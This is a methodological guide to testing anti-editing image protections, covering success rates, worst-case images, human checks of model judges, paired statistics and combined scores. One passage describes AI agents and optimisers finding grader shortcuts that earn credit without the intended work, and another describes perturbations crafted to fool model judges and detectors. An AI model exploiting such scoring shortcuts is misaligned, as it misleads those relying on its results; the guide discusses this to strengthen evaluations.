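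Effect scores also need to be checked on cases with a presumed answer. *Anti-Tamper Protection for Unauthorized Individual Image Generation* (2025) tests six scores on portraits from a generator trained on either unprotected photographs or ones protected with Anti-DreamBooth. A useful score should separate the two groups. The test uses ROC curves, which plot the share of one group labeled correctly against the share of the other labeled wrongly at every possible threshold. This check takes little extra work, but it assumes that Anti-DreamBooth usually succeeds. A score that only detects Anti-DreamBooth's characteristic texture could also pass.

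Two different measures can still miss the same flaw, so a good score on both does not prove that a change is invisible.

### Show the worst tenth

An average describes a protection poorly when its strength varies between images. *BlurGuard* adapts the perturbation to each image, so its PSNR varies widely. The tester should therefore also report the average for the tenth of images that changed most, and show some of them.

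Reporting even a standard deviation alongside the average helps readers estimate how well the least protected images are protected. For their most tamper-resistant version, Kang and colleagues report an average protection, measured as LPIPS, of 0.743 before any attack, with a standard deviation of 0.081. If the values are roughly normally distributed, the least protected tenth of images average about 0.60, still far above the original autoencoder's 0.225. The average is a fair summary in this case, although a test with a single seed can't measure how much the result for one image varies between attempts.

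Finding the tenth of images where edits succeed most often takes several edits per image, because a single yes-or-no verdict on each image isn't enough to rank them. Picking the worst images from noisy results also exaggerates how poorly they are protected. If every image were edited 15 times and each edit had a 24% chance of success, the tenth with the most successes would still show a success rate above 40%, even though all the images were equally well protected. Using half the edits to find the worst images and the other half to score them removes this error. Rarer failures can still go unnoticed, since a severe failure on one portrait in a hundred barely changes the average of the worst ten.

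### Count the edits that work

The main result should be the share of edits that achieve the purpose, reported alongside the same share for unprotected images. The test should use prompts and seeds that were not used to optimise the perturbation. Gu and colleagues use unseen seeds and pair each of 500 images with its original instruction and five new ones, giving 3,000 image-instruction pairs.

The usual success rate is calculated per attempt, but an adversary can keep trying. If 79% of edits fail and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69%. Attempts on the same image are probably not independent, so the real figure may be lower. Testers can measure it directly by making five attempts on each image and reporting the share of images with at least one success.

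An adversary can also edit the output again. Tang and Bharati point out that the usual single-edit tests don't measure how protection changes over a series of edits. If the first edit removes the perturbation but leaves the person recognisable, the second edit starts from an unprotected image. A test of repeated editing should record success after every edit.

Counting successful edits takes a lot of computation. With 100 images, five prompts and five seeds, each protection requires 2,500 edits, and the unprotected baseline requires another 2,500. Even then, the evaluation may miss edits that would succeed on a sixth attempt or with an unusual prompt.

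### Let an informed tester attack it

Someone who knows how the protection works should try to defeat it, and should gain something from succeeding. Zhao and colleagues tested purifiers that needed no knowledge of the protection, but an informed tester designs the image processing to defeat the particular tool.

Even simple image processing can change a result substantially. Grebe and colleagues strengthened VETO by optimising it over randomly transformed images. Edits of the protected images succeeded at 3% of the unprotected rate without processing, but at 55% of that rate after JPEG compression and resizing, which imitate a social-media upload.

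The tester should attack the scoring as well. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026), which concerns the analysis of compiled software, describes how a benchmark's developers set AI agents against its real grader and close every shortcut that earns credit without the intended work. For an image test, the tester could likewise give an optimiser or an agent the scoring code and reward any pass. Optimisers have already found such shortcuts with images. For example, Croce and colleagues turned a grey image into noise that matched a photograph's CLIP embedding.

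This step may take a specialist days or weeks. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, and *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about its collection of images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures. A detector that fails on these images is not robust, but one that passes may still fail against an attack designed for it.

### Have people check a sample and the borderline cases

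People should judge every borderline output and a random sample of the rest. An output is borderline if the model judges disagree about it or its score is close to a threshold. The borderline outputs probably include many of the errors, and the random sample reveals errors that the models make with confidence.

Suppose two models disagree on 260 of 1,000 edits. People judge all 260, plus a random 150 of the other 740. If they find that 50% of the disputed edits and 80% of the sampled ones failed, the estimated failure rate is 0.26 · 50% + 0.74 · 80%, or about 72%. Pooling all 410 verdicts without these weights would give 61%, because the disputed edits would count too heavily. With three people per picture and 15 seconds per verdict, the judging takes about five person-hours.

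Human checks also guard against attacks on the model judges. A trace of the perturbation in the edited picture might cause a judge to score a successful edit as a failure. If the judge is given the protected photograph for comparison, it receives the full perturbation, so the tester should supply the clean original instead. Adding a second model may not be enough. Eddoubi and colleagues optimised perturbations against seven AI-image detectors at once, and the perturbations also fooled detectors outside that group, including commercial ones. Judging edits is a different task, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a new judge is safe.

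### Working through 79% against 70%

On Stable Diffusion 3 with the original prompts, Dong and colleagues report an ISR of 79% for SIFM and 70% for Semantic Attack, the runner-up. Each figure comes from 100 images. If the two sets of verdicts were independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.79 · 0.21 / 100 + 0.70 · 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.061

The 95% interval is 9 ± 1.96 · 6.1 points, or about −3 to 21. This range includes both a large advantage for SIFM and a small one for Semantic Attack, so the comparison doesn't establish which is better.

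But both methods were applied to the same 100 images, so the paired results could settle the question. Only the images on which one method succeeded and the other failed help to separate them. SIFM must have succeeded on nine more of these images than Semantic Attack did, but we can't tell from the two percentages how many there were in total.

| Only SIFM succeeded | Only Semantic Attack succeeded | 95% interval for the difference |
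|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 3 to 15 points |
| 15 | 6 | 0 to 18 points |
| 30 | 21 | −5 to 23 points |

All three rows fit the published percentages. An exact test, which treats each image where only one attack succeeded as a coin toss, would show a significant advantage for SIFM at the usual 5% level if Semantic Attack alone succeeded on four images or fewer. Publishing one line of results per image would let any reader do this calculation and would take the researchers almost no extra work.

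The results with new prompts are better evidence. SIFM's ISR was 65% and Semantic Attack's was 48%, with five edits of each of the 100 images. Even if all five edits of an image had the same outcome, leaving only 100 independent results per method, the interval for the 17-point difference would be about 3 to 31 points. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain SIFM's lead, though judge error still could.

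### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge's sensitivity is the share of failed edits that it correctly labels as failures, and its specificity is the share of successful edits that it correctly labels as successes. The observed failure rate is

observed = sensitivity · true + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true)

which gives

true = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If both are 80%, SIFM's observed 79% corresponds to a true rate of (0.79 − 0.20) / 0.60, or about 98%, and Semantic Attack's 70% corresponds to about 83%. The correction increases the gap from 9 points to 15, but it also widens the gap's interval to about −5 to 35, so SIFM's lead is no more certain than before.

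The corrected rates depend heavily on the sensitivity and specificity assumed for the judges. If both are 90%, the corrected rates are 86% and 75%. If both are 75%, SIFM's corrected rate would be 108%, which is impossible. Dong and colleagues report how often their judges agreed with people, but not the judges' sensitivity or specificity.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both methods. Suppose two protections each stop 80% of edits, and the judge's specificity is 80% for both, but its sensitivity to failed edits is 90% for one and 80% for the other. The observed rates are then 76% and 68%. The judge's errors alone produce this 8-point gap, which is almost as large as the published one.

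Grebe and colleagues found evidence of such differences when they had both Gemini 3.5 Flash and people rate 150 closed-frame edits on FIBO-Edit. The table shows the share of edits each rated successful.

| Protection | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 86.0% |
| PhotoGuard | 35.3% | 59.3% |
| EditShield | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| DeContext | 5.3% | 20.0% |
| VETO | 5.3% | 12.7% |

The model rated EditShield about five points worse than DeContext, while people rated it 18 points worse. The model was too strict here, but it was more lenient than people on the editor FLUX.2 in another collection, where it accepted 78.7% of unprotected edits and people accepted 67.3%. Testers therefore need to measure the model's error rate separately for each editor and protection, which requires more human judgements.

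### Three scores or one

*Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls the comparison by Ye and colleagues ProtectionBenchmark, and describes it as treating protection as a trade-off between fidelity, strength and robustness. Fidelity is how little the protected picture differs from the original, strength is how much the protection disrupts the generator, and robustness is how well that disruption survives processing. Ye and colleagues report a range of measures at several budgets, so readers can see when a tool does well on one of the three and badly on another.

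A combined score makes ranking easier. Grebe and colleagues use

D = √[LPIPS² + (edit success rate / unprotected success rate)²]

where lower is better. They choose each method's budget by finding the lowest D among five. This has a sound purpose, because comparing different methods at the same L-infinity budget can be unfair, and they also publish the results at all five budgets.

D can still be gamed. An unprotected image scores 1, while a blank picture with an LPIPS of 0.7 would score 0.7 because no edit of it could succeed. That would beat PhotoGuard's 0.83 on the EditBench collection with FIBO-Edit, even though the blank picture is useless to its owner. The judge's mistakes also distort D. In the same test, DeContext scores better than VETO when the judge counts successful edits (0.43 against 0.49), but worse when people count them (0.55 against 0.48). People counted 34.3% of edits as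 successful against DeContext and 19.0% against VETO.

A combined score can also hide disagreements between its parts. *Proactive Defense Benchmark against Deepfake Generation* finds that measures of fidelity and identity capture separate aspects of a defence and often support conflicting conclusions. It is safer to require a minimum result on each of the three aspects and use a combined score only to choose among methods that meet all three minimums. Developers will still aim just above the minimums, but they can't make up for an unusable picture with a low edit success rate.

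### A checklist for reading a claim

- **Purpose:** What can an adversary no longer do, and would the owner care?
- **Baseline:** How often did the same edits succeed on unprotected images?
- **Timing:** Did the researchers choose the thresholds and settings before they saw the test results, or on separate images?
- **Closeness:** Which measure, version and reference did they use, and did the optimiser use the same measure?
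- **Visibility:** Did people compare the protected images with the originals at full size?
- **Worst cases:** How bad are the worst tenth of images, and does the paper show any of them?
- **Success:** Does the main score count edits that achieve the purpose, or only the distance between outputs?
- **Attempts:** How many prompts and seeds did each image face, and how often did at least one attempt succeed?
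- **Sample:** How many different images are behind the percentage, and does the interval for the difference exclude zero?
- **Judge:** How often was the judge wrong for each protection, and did people check cases on which the models agreed?
- **Processing and transfer:** What happened after compression, resizing and purification, and on an editor that the optimiser never used?
- **Opposition:** Did somebody who knew the method, and had a reason to defeat it, try to?
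- **Data:** Can a reader get the result for every image?
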